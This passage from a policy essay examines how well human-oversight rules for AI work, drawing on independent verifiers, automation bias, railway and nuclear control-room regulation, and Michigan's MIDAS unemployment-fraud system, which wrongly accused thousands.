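Some of the bill's supporters want private reviewers to do this work. In a press release collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI policy group, calls for a competitive market of "independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. Competition might keep verifiers up to date, but if developers choose and pay them, they have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities before 2008. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five companies to assess, a government-run service could be faster and more independent.

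A review before release can't cover everything customers will do with a model. A hospital or benefits office that uses the model for something serious should therefore review that use itself, along the lines Green proposed. Congress has paid less attention to review by deployers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that the draft circulating in June left most deployers outside its direct scope. A good civilian review process would also cover major updates, since a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. It would also publish what reviewers refused and why, which the Pentagon doesn't do.

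### Approving everything, and standards with nothing behind them

A rule that a person must approve every output appeals to legislators because it is short and sounds strict. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default answer in American policy on government AI, from the White House's framework to state bills.

A plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, shows how little a promise to keep a human in the loop can mean. Dooling recounts in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that DOGE proposed to delete half of all federal regulations with AI, using 7% of the human effort the job would otherwise need. As reassurance, it said lawyers would spend 30 minutes on each rule. That would have put a human in the loop every time, but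 half an hour, though long for a permission box, is far too short to decide whether repealing a rule is lawful.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor, adds that approving a draft differs from writing one. People often discover flaws in their reasoning as they write, while editors tend to accept a draft's framing. She therefore argues that officials who owe the public reasons must write them without AI. Her rule may be too strict for routine notices, but the difference between writing and approving explains why a diligent reader can approve a document they would never have written.

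A flexible standard also misleads when civilian rules borrow it. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has meaning for an American officer because the law of war supplies the tests and a superior can punish the officer for ignoring them. A company that adopts "appropriate human oversight" for its chatbot decides for itself what is appropriate, and it can change its mind when the work gets expensive. European law imposes actual requirements, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, warns that EU rules on human involvement may provide the appearance of oversight without its substance.

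Discipline can also discourage good judgement. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. Its maker insists that the risk score isn't meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, while nobody is likely to prosecute one who leaves a cancer patient in pain. Doctors therefore have a strong reason to defer to a high score, although they are formally free to overrule it. A standard of judgement needs to be backed by law that takes both kinds of error seriously.

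### What railways and reactors do instead

Some civilian regulators with long experience of people working with dangerous machines require a human and also set the conditions that person works under. Crootof and colleagues describe the American rules, as they stood in 2022, for systems that stop a train automatically to prevent an accident. The Federal Railroad Administration tells designers to keep the driver actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, so that attention doesn't drift. The driver must get enough warning to act, and must be told what the automation has done and why. Urgent information must go in the middle of the display, which may use no more than seven colours.

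The nuclear rules grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor partly melted down. Operators uncovered the core by mistake. An instrument indicated that an open valve was closed, and none showed whether water still covered the core. Certain applicants to build a reactor must now submit a control-room design based on current research into how people use machines, along with plans for training and emergencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing the controls and displays are 563 pages long.

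The Food and Drug Administration requires tests with the intended users for certain medical devices, but it gives little guidance on screens beyond that they should be logical and intuitive. This is probably because patients and nurses use devices in many more places than engineers run reactors. A regulator can specify less when users and settings vary more. They vary more for general-purpose AI than for medical devices, reactors or railways, so a railway-style rulebook for chatbots would not work, although one for a hospital's scan-sorting tool would be practical.

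These examples fit the verdicts in the table fairly well. Training, testing and approval before use work for a fixed task with known operators. Crootof and colleagues call the three regimes successful, but they don't compare accident rates before and after the rules. They also concede that preventing train crashes is a much simpler goal than protecting dignity or fairness.

Railway rules require companies to write down what they assume about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience, and this requirement would suit almost any deployer. A benefits office could record its assumption that staff will catch nine in ten wrongful refusals, then plant a few each month and count how many staff catch. If they catch only three in ten, the office needs a different safeguard.

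### The case for a simple approval rule

A legislator might object that "a person must approve it" is at least a rule that a small employer can understand and a court can apply. The better alternatives need skilled regulators, who may take years to hire. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, despite its title, calls human oversight a necessary safeguard, though it argues that the EU's version rests on faulty assumptions about human judgement. Green doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone either.

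The best evidence for the simple rule comes from Michigan. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes many of them never checked, and began taking their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. Michigan reversed about 44,000 cases and agreed, in settling a lawsuit, to involve a human in every fraud decision.

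The reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. But the gap is large enough that even a crude rule requiring human review would probably have spared many people. The remaining 44% error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud. A state that only added reviewers would still have wrongly accused people on a huge scale, even though a person had approved every accusation.

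A person can also refuse for reasons nobody thought to write into a procedure. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was probably a false alarm and, against orders, didn't treat it as an attack. A single case can't show how often people get such calls right, and the crew of the USS Vincennes got one badly wrong. But Petrov's case is a reason to keep a person with real authority wherever a false alarm could be catastrophic and there is time to doubt it.

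The simple rule is therefore worth keeping for decisions that penalise a particular person, such as accusing them of fraud, stopping their benefits or dismissing them. There are few enough of these decisions for someone to read each file, and waiting usually does the person no harm. The law should also require the agency to record how long reviewers spend and how often they disagree with the system. If the reviewers in Michigan had reported rejecting most of what MIDAS sent them, the agency would have had a clear reason to switch it off.
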